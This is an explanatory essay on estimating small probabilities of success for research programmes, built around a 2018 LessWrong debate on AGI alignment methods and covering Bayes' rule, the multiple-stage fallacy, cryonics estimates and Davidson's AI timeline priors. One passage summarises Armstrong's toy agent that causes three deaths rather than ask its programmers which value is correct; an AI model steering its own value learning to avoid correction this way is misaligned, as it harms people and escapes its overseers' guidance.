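# Weighing a research programme whose overall chance of success is small and whose steps differ in progress

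## The question and the 2018 exchange that raised it

A research programme is a line of work with a stated final goal and several steps towards it. Some programmes deserve attention even though they will probably fail, because the goal matters a great deal or because nobody has a better plan. AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act in line with human interests, has many such programmes. Anyone choosing among them needs a way to estimate a small chance of success, and to revise the estimate when one step advances and another does not.

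Suppose programmes A and B aim at the same goal, and each has four steps it must complete to succeed. An informed observer gives each programme about one chance in a hundred. Researchers on A have finished two of their steps, and researchers on B have finished none. Whether A is the better bet depends on whether the observer settled on one in a hundred before or after hearing about the two finished steps. It may also depend on how many people ever worked on B. Someone could fairly object that nobody can tell one chance in a hundred from one in three hundred, so comparing the totals is hopeless and only the steps are worth looking at.

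### Some probability

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with J. Doe, a randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive that day died during the year, so the probability that Doe died is roughly 0.0087. Of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, so the probability that Doe died given that Doe was 75 or older is 1.36 / 16.6, or 0.082. Conversely, the probability that Doe was 75 or older given that Doe died is 1.36 / 2.4, or 0.57.

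A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. For a person who has not yet heard Doe's age, the prior for Doe's death is 0.0087. Once they have learned the age, the prior for Doe's death becomes 0.082 when they consider the next piece of evidence, such as Doe having spent the spring in hospital.

Bayes' rule connects the prior to the conditional probability:

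P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Multiplying Doe's prior of 0.0087 by 0.57 / 0.060, which is about 9.4, again gives 0.082. That multiplier is the update factor, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the probability of a hypothesis. It is above 1 when the evidence is more likely given the hypothesis than it is overall, and below 1 when it is less likely. The rule so far only relates numbers to one another. Conditionalization is the further norm that a person who becomes certain of E should adopt P(H | E) as their new probability for H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats it as the most important rule of inference for Bayesians.

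Odds express the same information as a probability. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse at 7-to-5 odds of winning has a 7/12 chance. Bayes' rule is simplest in this form, because the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form*, an Alignment Forum tutorial, uses an invented disease as an example. Of 100 students, 20 are sick and 80 healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a ratio of 3 to 1. A student who tests positive therefore has odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. A test with rates of 60% and 20% would have moved the odds by the same amount, because the change depends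 only on the ratio, which is again 3 to 1.

A programme with a one in a hundred chance of success has odds of 1 to 99. If a piece of news is three times as likely for a programme that will succeed as for one that will fail, the odds become 3 to 99 and the probability about 2.9%. When the probability is this small, tripling the odds nearly triples the probability.

### Worley's argument

On 5 July 2018 Gordon Worley posted part of a draft paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI alignment write, and asked for criticism. *RFC* (short for "request for comments"; Worley, 2018) concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with something like the full range of human abilities. Nobody knows whether an AGI would have a mind, and Worley wanted to know which answer people should assume when designing alignment methods.

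According to Worley, the assumption matters because it determines which methods are available. If an AGI is mindless, people can only modify its algorithms or shape its behaviour. If it is "mindful", they can also use what Worley called philosophical methods, which would work on the system's epistemology (how it comes to know things), ontology (its picture of what exists) and axiology (its values).

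Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, held that AGI will probably bring either catastrophe or enormous benefit, with little in between. Trusting an alignment scheme that then fails (a false positive) would therefore be astronomically worse than rejecting one that would have worked (a false negative). By that standard, assuming that AGI has no mind looks safer at first. Methods built on that assumption should still work if AGI does have a mind, since they never relied on the mind's absence, whereas the philosophical methods would have nothing to act on if it had none.

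Worley then reversed the verdict, arguing that the methods available for a mindless AGI will probably fail anyway. In the draft, Worley objected to behavioural methods by citing Goodhart's curse, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means that when someone optimises hard for a measure of a value, the measure and the value diverge. In the August 2019 revision of *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley illustrated the underlying effect with a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. Shaping an AGI's behaviour means measuring the behaviour and optimising the measurement, which risks the same divergence. Worley also argued in the draft that past attempts to give people arbitrary values by managing their behaviour have failed, and that evolving computer programs often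 exploit the measures their designers set.

Worley argued against algorithmic methods from the history of AI. "Good old-fashioned AI", the attempt to build intelligence from hand-written rules for manipulating symbols, failed because people could not write complex and detailed enough programs. AI researchers got further only when they specified fairly simple computations and applied them to large amounts of data. Worley inferred that human programmers would probably fail in the same way if they tried to write alignment into an AGI's algorithms. That left the philosophical methods, which require assuming a mind, despite the greater risk of false positives.

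One commenter, Michaël Trazzi, restated the argument in numbered steps and pointed out that it rests on an unstated assumption that an aligned AGI is more probable given philosophical methods than given behavioural or algorithmic ones. Worley agreed. Another commenter, daozaich, argued that if people ever do build AGI out of symbolic rules, they will already have overcome the difficulty that defeated earlier attempts, so aligning such a system would look less hard too. Worley accepted this as a reasonable conclusion for a reader who had seen only the draft, but preferred to risk wasted effort rather than accept a higher chance of catastrophe.

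### Cousin_it's objection

The longest thread began when a pseudonymous commenter, cousin_it, responded to one sentence in the post. Worley had written, citing two papers, that philosophical methods would probably work by keeping an AGI's ontology and values in line with human interests as they change. Cousin_it called this point the key to the whole post but thought it was wrong, because both papers allow for systems without minds and cousin_it knew of no alignment idea that would apply only to systems with minds.

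In the first paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. "Ontology" here means a finite state model, with a set of hidden states, a matrix for each action giving the probabilities of moving between states, and another matrix giving the probabilities of what the agent observes. The goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state. De Blanc looks for a probabilistic map from the new model's states to the old model's states that lets each model stand in for the other as closely as possible when predicting the results of actions and observations. The old utility function then applies to the new states through this map. In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there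 are five. The best map found in ten runs of a simple search gave the new rightmost position a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that learn their values while they act. "Values" are again utility functions, and the agent weights several of them by the probability that each is correct. Armstrong's running example is an agent split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is correct. By its present values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up doing either, for an average of 1. It therefore causes the three deaths without asking, because that is worth 1.5. The problem is that the agent judges future actions by its present values,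 and much of the paper is about the conditions under which an agent has no reason to steer its own learning.

Worley replied that neither paper makes sense without reference to the mental, because ontology and values exist only in minds. Worley argued that describing a mindless system as having them wrongly treats it as a person.

Cousin_it answered with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and large enough patterns can work as a computer. In the example, one such computer searches through ten-by-ten starting patterns until it finds one that unfolds into exactly 100 gliders, then destroys itself and puts that pattern in its place. Cousin_it held that, although nothing about this machine is mysterious, one can say it has an ontology (the world is an infinite grid of cells) and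 values (it wants 100 gliders), and that de Blanc's paper makes perfect sense when the words are used this way.

To Worley this looked like the equivocation that had misled symbolic AI. A short program that counts the letter "a" in a file holds a number that matches the file, but it is the human reader who interprets the number as a count; the program understands nothing about files. It has a purpose only as an observer would describe it. (Worley, a panpsychist, thought that even such programs have something mental about them, though not necessarily what people read into them.)

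Cousin_it set aside the metaphysical question of what minds are and argued that the two papers were not meant to be only about systems that have them. The rest of the post relied on some techniques working only on such systems, so, in cousin_it's view, it "kinda falls apart".

### From the papers to the probabilities

Worley answered that the post reasoned about likelihoods, and that the two papers were only examples that looked a bit like research in the right direction. In Worley's view, cousin_it disagreed with the "order of magnitude" of the likelihoods Worley assigned, because cousin_it thought philosophical techniques unlikely or unnecessary. Worley considered that a different sort of criticism from showing that the argument depended on a false proposition.

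Cousin_it did not address the distinction, but argued that the papers' techniques work or fail whether or not the AI has a mind. In cousin_it's view, the papers use "ontology" and "values" as suggestive words for mathematics, much as people say "learning" in "reinforcement learning". Cousin_it concluded that there was no evidence that techniques depending on a mind are possible.

Worley replied that there was such evidence and that it did not depend on the two papers, but the post did not go into it. Worley added that there was no strong evidence that mindless techniques will work. The post had therefore concentrated on showing that they are unlikely to succeed. This lowered their probability below the prior for mindful techniques, which Worley set at the probability that any class of techniques will work. A class of techniques is a group of methods that share a working principle, such as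 all methods that act only on behaviour. According to Worley, the only evidence against mindful techniques was speculative arguments that mental phenomena do not exist, a question on which the post had suspended judgement.

Worley gave no figures, but invented ones can show the structure of the argument. If any class of alignment techniques starts with a one in a hundred chance of success, and Goodhart's curse and the record of symbolic AI are evidence against the mindless class that lowers its chance by a factor of ten, that class ends up at one in a thousand. Nothing comparable counts against the mindful class, so it stays at one in a hundred and is the more likely to succeed, although nobody has made it work.

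Cousin_it replied that the probability of "the whole quest succeeding" seems small either way, and that small probabilities are hard to tell apart, but that progress on individual steps can be compared. In cousin_it's view, researchers had taken small but solid steps toward understanding the alignment of mindless AI, such as the concept of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained system err. Research on mindful AI had produced no comparable advance, so cousin_it concluded that the weight of evidence was against Worley's position.

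No one replied to that comment. Worley later returned to the opening objection and asked cousin_it whether it meant that other methods already address everything we would call mental. If so, Worley thought, the objection reflected uncertainty about the mental and did not challenge the line of reasoning. Cousin_it did not answer. The preprint of the full paper, dated later that July, kept the disputed passage almost word for word. The 2019 revision dropped the argument from symbolic AI and rested the case against mindless methods on Goodhart's curse alone, but still cited de Blanc and Armstrong in support of the same sentence.

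In the whole exchange neither of them wrote down a probability, which makes it hard to say how far apart they were. It leaves several questions, all of which apply equally to programmes A and B:

- How does anyone get from a list of required steps to a figure such as one in a hundred, and how much trust does the figure deserve?
- Does a class of techniques that nobody has tried keep the prior of any class of techniques?
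- How far should a finished step raise the estimate for the whole programme, and how far should the absence of finished steps lower it when few people have tried?
- Did cousin_it dispute the size of a probability, or the truth of a premise on which the probability rested?
- If both chances are small, can anyone say which is larger, and by enough to matter for what researchers do next?

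## How multiplying steps gives a small probability

A required step is a step without which a programme cannot succeed. If a programme has four required steps and needs nothing else, its chance of success is the probability that researchers complete all four. The probability of completing two steps is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Extending this to more steps gives the chain rule:

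P(S1 and S2 and S3 and S4) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2, S3)

Every factor after the first is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The last is the chance of completing step four if researchers have completed the other three, which may be very different from today's estimate for step four. Today's estimates can replace the conditional probabilities only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at some of them is no evidence about the others.

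Small changes in the probability of each step can greatly change the overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, while ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. For a programme with four steps, like A or B, an overall chance of 1% corresponds to about 32% per step. At 25% per step the total is 0.4%, and at 40% it is 2.6%, more than six times as high. Few people could say with confidence whether an untried piece of research has a 25% or a 40% chance of working.

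### Silver's forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives about 1.6%.

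By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver had given each of the remaining two a probability of 0.5, so his method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination, and in May Silver published a long post-mortem on the failed forecast (Morris, 2016).

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate a mistake he thought common. Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. Yudkowsky allowed that a low probability might have been reasonable in August 2015. A forecaster could have given Trump about 38% at each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together. These estimates would have agreed with the markets in March and still given a total of about 1.6%. The market prices are therefore evidence against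 how Silver divided the doubt among the stages, and much weaker evidence against his total.

### Steps that share a cause

Yudkowsky mainly objected that people multiply probabilities without conditioning them on the earlier stages. He guessed that Silver had pictured Trump collecting delegates in the race as it looked in August, rather than in one where Trump had already won the early contests. People may make this mistake even when they know the rule. Yudkowsky suspected that imagining a surprising success changes people's minds much less than seeing one does.

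An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a research problem is tractable, in which case each of four required steps has a 0.9 chance of success. Otherwise each has a 0.2 chance. Nobody knows which is the case. Considered on its own, each step has a chance of

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

Multiplying four of these gives 0.5%. The correct calculation treats the two possibilities separately:

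0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0656 + 0.0014 = 0.067

The true chance is 6.7%, more than twelve times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if each step's chance is calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing the first two steps is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.117. The second step therefore has a chance of 0.117 / 0.27, or 43%, given the first. The third has a 68% chance given the first two, and the fourth has an 84% chance given the first three. These probabilities rise because, if several steps have succeeded, the problem was probably tractable.

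Almost all of the 6.7% comes from the possibility that the problem is tractable. If the probability of tractability were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the total would fall by about half, to 3.4%. Raising the chance of each step in the hard case from 0.2 to 0.3 would add only about half a percentage point. Someone estimating this programme's chances would do better to spend time on whether the problem is tractable than on each of the four steps.

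Dependence between steps can also make the product of their separate probabilities too high. For example, researchers might complete an early step only by adopting a simplification that makes a later step harder.

### Other routes and cautious numbers

The chain rule gives only the probability of succeeding through the listed steps. If a programme can succeed in some other way, the probability of that has to be added, which people who list stages often forget. According to Arbital, Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was the subject of the sixth. Yudkowsky thought that alternative routes were not critical to Silver's error, but he had seen them matter in other cases.

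Worley treated the chance that an AGI has a mind as one factor in the chance that philosophical methods would work. If cousin_it was right that the techniques in the two cited papers do not depend on the AGI having a mind, the chance that those techniques work should not be multiplied by that factor.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people tend to give middling probabilities. For an outcome that depends on ten steps to have a 90% chance of happening, each step needs a probability of about 99%. Someone who thinks no step should get more than 90% will give the outcome at most about 35%. Dividing the steps further lowers the result, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to keep dividing.

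Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. To reach the market's 74% for Trump in March, a forecaster needed something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Without the market as a guide, those estimates might have seemed rash. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that overconfidence in flimsy models is a much bigger problem than excessive caution. Another replied that excessive caution leads to overconfidence here, because a string of overly cautious probabilities multiplies into an extreme one. A forecaster who gives a modest 80% to each of twenty steps ends up more than 98% sure that the outcome will not happen.

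Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, but the three faults don't support so strong a claim. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it cannot be the fallacy. If the stages are all required and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right, however small. A commenter on the post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this by letting a critic point to the stages without showing which mistake the estimator made.

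### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

That complaint was about Yudkowsky's other example, an attempt to estimate the chances of cryonics working. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Jeff Kaufman made the estimate to decide whether to sign up for cryonics. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) valued certain revival at about $10,000 a year. Membership cost about $300 a year, so it was worth buying if the chance of revival was better than 1 in 33. People Kaufman knew from LessWrong had guessed 1 in 2, and someone else less than one in a million, but none of them had given reasons. Kaufman therefore listed what could go wrong, from a mistake in the paperwork to the cost of running a revived person as a computer simulation, and put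 a probability on each item.

According to a footnote, each probability was conditional on nothing earlier on the list having gone wrong. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company are related, so the figure for bankruptcy covered only cases in which society survived.

The next year, Kaufman (2012, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*) took a list of 24 items to a group of people on a bus and began by explaining the conditioning to them. Everyone settled on an answer to each question before anyone shared theirs. Six people's estimates of the chance of success, including Kaufman's, ranged from 65% down to about 1 in 1,500.

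The list showed where much of the disagreement came from. Kaufman gave a 95% chance that current freezing methods do not preserve enough of the brain, largely because of a neuroscientist's comment about damage to synapses. The most optimistic person gave this a 0% chance. Their totals were 1 in 1,500 and 65%, which differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, and this item accounts for a factor of 20. If they had given only their totals, they would have had no obvious place to start arguing.

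Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied to Yudkowsky's charges one at a time. On conditioning, Kaufman pointed to the footnote. On alternative routes, Kaufman saw only one main path from freezing to revival. Physically reviving the frozen body was possible in principle, but Kaufman gave it less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. Kaufman admitted that the first version of the list had been too pessimistic, because its many catch-all "other" entries together gave a 75% chance of failure, but said that a later version had fixed this. Kaufman also had not been looking for a low answer, having hoped that cryonics would work and set the threshold for signing up before doing the sums.

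Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to condition far enough, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how the difficulty might affect the cryonics estimate. By the commenter's reading, Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, and in that world people would also be more likely to develop revival technology. To allow for this, an estimator would have to revisit every later item on the list and ask how each possible explanation changed its probability.

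Kaufman's defence mostly succeeds against the specific charges. The estimate was conditional, and Yudkowsky did not name a neglected route. It is harder to tell whether the conditional probabilities were high enough, because nobody has been revived, so there is no outcome to check them against.

Kaufman also defended the general method. Businesses routinely estimate how many people who see an offer will buy by estimating the share who get through each stage, and Kaufman said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Neither gave figures. The method is also much easier for a business to use, because it can count how many past visitors got through each stage, while nobody has comparable counts for the steps of a new research programme.

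### The mirror image: lists of alternatives

Listing alternative routes can make the chance of success look too high, just as listing required steps can make it look too low. The chance that at least one route works is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail. If a programme has ten possible routes, and someone gives each a 10% chance assuming that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If the right figure was 3% per route, the answer should have been 26%. Someone who is reluctant to give any route less than a 10% chance can therefore make almost any programme look promising by thinking of more routes.

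Ignoring a shared cause makes a chain of required steps look less likely to succeed than it is, but it has the opposite effect when any one step is enough. Suppose any one of the four steps in the earlier example is enough for success. Treating them as independent, with a 27% chance each, gives a 72% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 63%, because all four are likely to fail together if the problem is intractable.

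The choice between a chain and a list therefore matters, and the same question often allows both. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* multiplied the probabilities of a series of premises and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares thought this was a little low, partly because such quick estimates had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy, and also put some probability on catastrophes that did not quite fit all three premises. But Soares thought the gap between 5% and 77% reflected real disagreement about the subject, not just different ways of dividing the question.

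*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related objection, that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asks whether a series of events will lead to catastrophe, but one could equally ask whether people will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Breaking that second question into steps could bias readers the other way, by making safety look improbable.

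An estimator can check the odds given for a research programme by working out the chance of success from the required steps, then separately working out the chance of failure from a list of ways to fail. If the two do not add up to 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

### Does a plan with fewer steps have a better chance?

Every extra factor below 1 makes a product smaller, so a plan with fewer steps can seem the better choice. Worley used this reasoning in the 2018 paper to compare two alignment methods, one whose success depends on five variables and one whose success depends on four. Worley argued that, all else equal, the method with four is more likely to produce an aligned AGI.

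A five-step plan cannot be more likely to succeed than a four-step plan if it includes all four of those steps, because it needs everything the shorter plan needs and one thing more. The same is true if every step in both plans has the same conditional probability. But a longer plan can be more likely to succeed if its steps have higher probabilities. Five steps at 0.8 each give 33%, while four steps at 0.6 each give only 13%.

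A longer plan can be more likely to succeed than a shorter one even if every step in both has the same chance on its own. With the shared cause from the earlier example, five steps with a 27% chance each have a 5.9% chance of all succeeding. Four independent steps with a 27% chance each have a 0.5% chance. Comparing plans with "all else equal" therefore means holding fixed how the steps depend on one another as well as how likely each is.

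The number of steps also depends partly on how the plan is described. Splitting a step with a 50% chance into two steps with about a 71% chance each leaves the plan's chance of success unchanged. A long list of steps may only mean that its author thought about the plan more carefully.

Worley then recommended simplifying the list by replacing two variables with a third from which both follow. This is good advice when it reveals a shared cause. Worley also suggested replacing a variable with a "simpler and more likely" one from which it can be deduced, but this cannot work as stated. If W implies X, then X is true whenever W is, so W cannot be more likely than X. If W only makes X probable, the calculation must still include the remaining doubt about X.

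Worley ultimately preferred the philosophical methods despite their extra assumption, arguing that all else was not equal. The choice then depends on how likely each kind of method is to work, which cannot be determined by counting variables.

### Experiments on splitting a question into parts

Psychologists have tested how dividing a question into parts changes the probabilities people give. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People judge an event more likely when the description spells out the ways it could happen. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" should seem more likely than "death from an accident", though they describe the same event.

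Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that doctors gave a set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them were named. They asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses named. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

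In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the four average estimates added up to 164%. When two groups of Toronto medical students each judged one of only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their averages added up to 99%. People therefore neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrating whatever they have to judge.

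The effect also influences practical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 students. Thirty-two percent of those who read a list of five possible diagnoses recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who saw only sinusitis mentioned. Outside medicine, *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* found that lawyers give higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in more detail.

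These results apply most directly to lists of alternatives. They suggest that listing 24 ways for cryonics to fail will tend to raise people's estimate of the chance of failure, and that listing ways for a research programme to succeed will tend to raise their estimate of the chance of success. They do not show that the shorter description is better. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended spelling out the alternatives to counter overconfidence in a single diagnosis.

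Researchers have mostly used estimates of quantities to test whether dividing a question into parts makes the answer more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a student newspaper. (J. Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher, is not the Armstrong whose paper Worley cited.) Some people estimated a quantity directly, and others estimated its parts, which the experimenters then multiplied. The error was the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so an error of 2 means the estimate was either double or half the true value.

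| Quantity | Typical error, direct estimate | Typical error, estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
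| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |

The last six quantities run into the millions or billions, and people had very little idea of their size. Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of these, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. On the same measure, splitting made the error for the small quantities about one and a half times as large.

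Later work also found benefits from splitting up time series. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, separated series into components driven by different causes. This more than halved the forecast error in nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for using the method, but had little effect in three that did not. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, reported that decomposition had generally reduced error by 35% in earlier research.

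A new research programme, however, has little past data, unlike a time series. None of MacGregor and Armstrong's ten questions was about the probability of a chain of events. They expected people to overestimate very small numbers, such as one in ten million, much as people underestimate very large ones, but they did not test this. Their conditions are still useful. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The habit of giving middling probabilities breaks the last condition, because it lowers the estimate for every likely step.

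MacGregor and Armstrong suggested deciding whether to divide a question by asking several people for both direct estimates and estimates built from parts, then keeping the direct ones if they vary less. Kaufman's figures allow a rough version of this test. The direct guesses about cryonics ran from 1 in 2 to less than one in a million, while the estimates from the list of 24 items ran from 65% to 1 in 1,500. The narrower range favours the list. But different people made the two sets of estimates, and the six on the bus heard one another's answers after each question, which may explain some of their agreement.

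## What prior to give a whole class of techniques

Someone without good figures for a programme's steps can start from the success rate of similar past efforts, which forecasters call a reference class. If one in twenty of those succeeded, 5% is a natural prior for the next. Worley used this kind of prior in 2018, giving mindful techniques the same probability of working as any class of techniques, but did not say which classes to count or how many had worked.

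### One programme, many classes

Suppose programme B tries to align an AGI by working on its values. B is then an AI alignment programme, a piece of mathematical research, an attempt to make a technology safe before anyone has built it, and a four-step plan with few people working on it. These four kinds of effort probably succeed at different rates, and nothing about B determines which rate to start from. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

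The same problem arises for J. Doe, whose chance of dying in 2000 was 0.0087 if we use the figure for all Americans and 0.082 if we use the figure for Americans aged 75 or older. If Doe was also a keen marathon runner, neither figure seems right. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which for Doe might be people over 75. Each further fact about Doe shrinks the class, until Doe is its only member and there are no statistics left. For a new research programme, two or three facts are enough to shrink the class to one member.

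Philosophers have mostly treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects versions of the other main theories of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Hájek's partial solution was to make conditional probability the basic notion. An elderly American, for example, then has one probability of dying given American nationality and another given old age, and there is no further fact about which is the real one. Hájek conceded that people must still decide which of the two to rely on.

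A Bayesian can correctly answer that the probability should be conditional on everything known about Doe. But no table of deaths covers that combination of facts, so the figure has to come partly from judgement.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) concludes that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for systems that predict many individual outcomes at once, though they cannot solve it for a single individual. With thousands of predictions, a forecaster can check whether the figures are right on average within different groups, such as old people or marathon runners. Forecasters can't yet make this check for AI alignment, which has perhaps a dozen classes of techniques, depending on who is counting, and no final outcome for any of them.

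### Davidson's method

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked out a prior for a goal that nobody had reached, and used it to estimate how likely people were to develop AGI by 2036. Davidson considered what someone should have believed by the end of 2020 if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that there was still no AGI.

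One traditional answer is Laplace's rule, which he applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year since 1956 was a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

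Davidson rejected this figure because the rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The failures since 1956 lower the estimate but don't remove the initial over-optimism, so 20% is also too high.

The rule's answer also depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the correct unit. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

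Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The name comes from treating the prior as a record of imaginary trials, some of which succeeded. With more of them, the estimator is surer of the first-trial probability and moves away from it more slowly.
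- The start time is the date from which failures count. Failure before that date says almost nothing about the chance of success after it.
- The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes, and n trials have failed, then

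chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer on Davidson's report, shows the effect of v, the number of virtual successes. Suppose the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success and 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the next trial's chance drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. With a much smaller value, such as 0.1, fifty years of failure would cut an annual chance of 1/100 to 1/600, even though fifty failures would not be very surprising at those odds.

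Davidson's central first-trial probability for AGI was 1/300 per year. After 64 failures, with one virtual success, this becomes 1/364. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then m / (N − 1 + n + m), which for the 16 years to 2036 is

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

(The explainer mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. It is the chance by 2036.)

Sixty-four years without success lowered the annual chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364. Under Laplace's rule, the same years lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. In general, the less likely someone thought success was at the start, the less they learn from failure. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. He also concluded that anyone with an estimate far below 5% must either have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or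 thousands of years, or be relying on other evidence.

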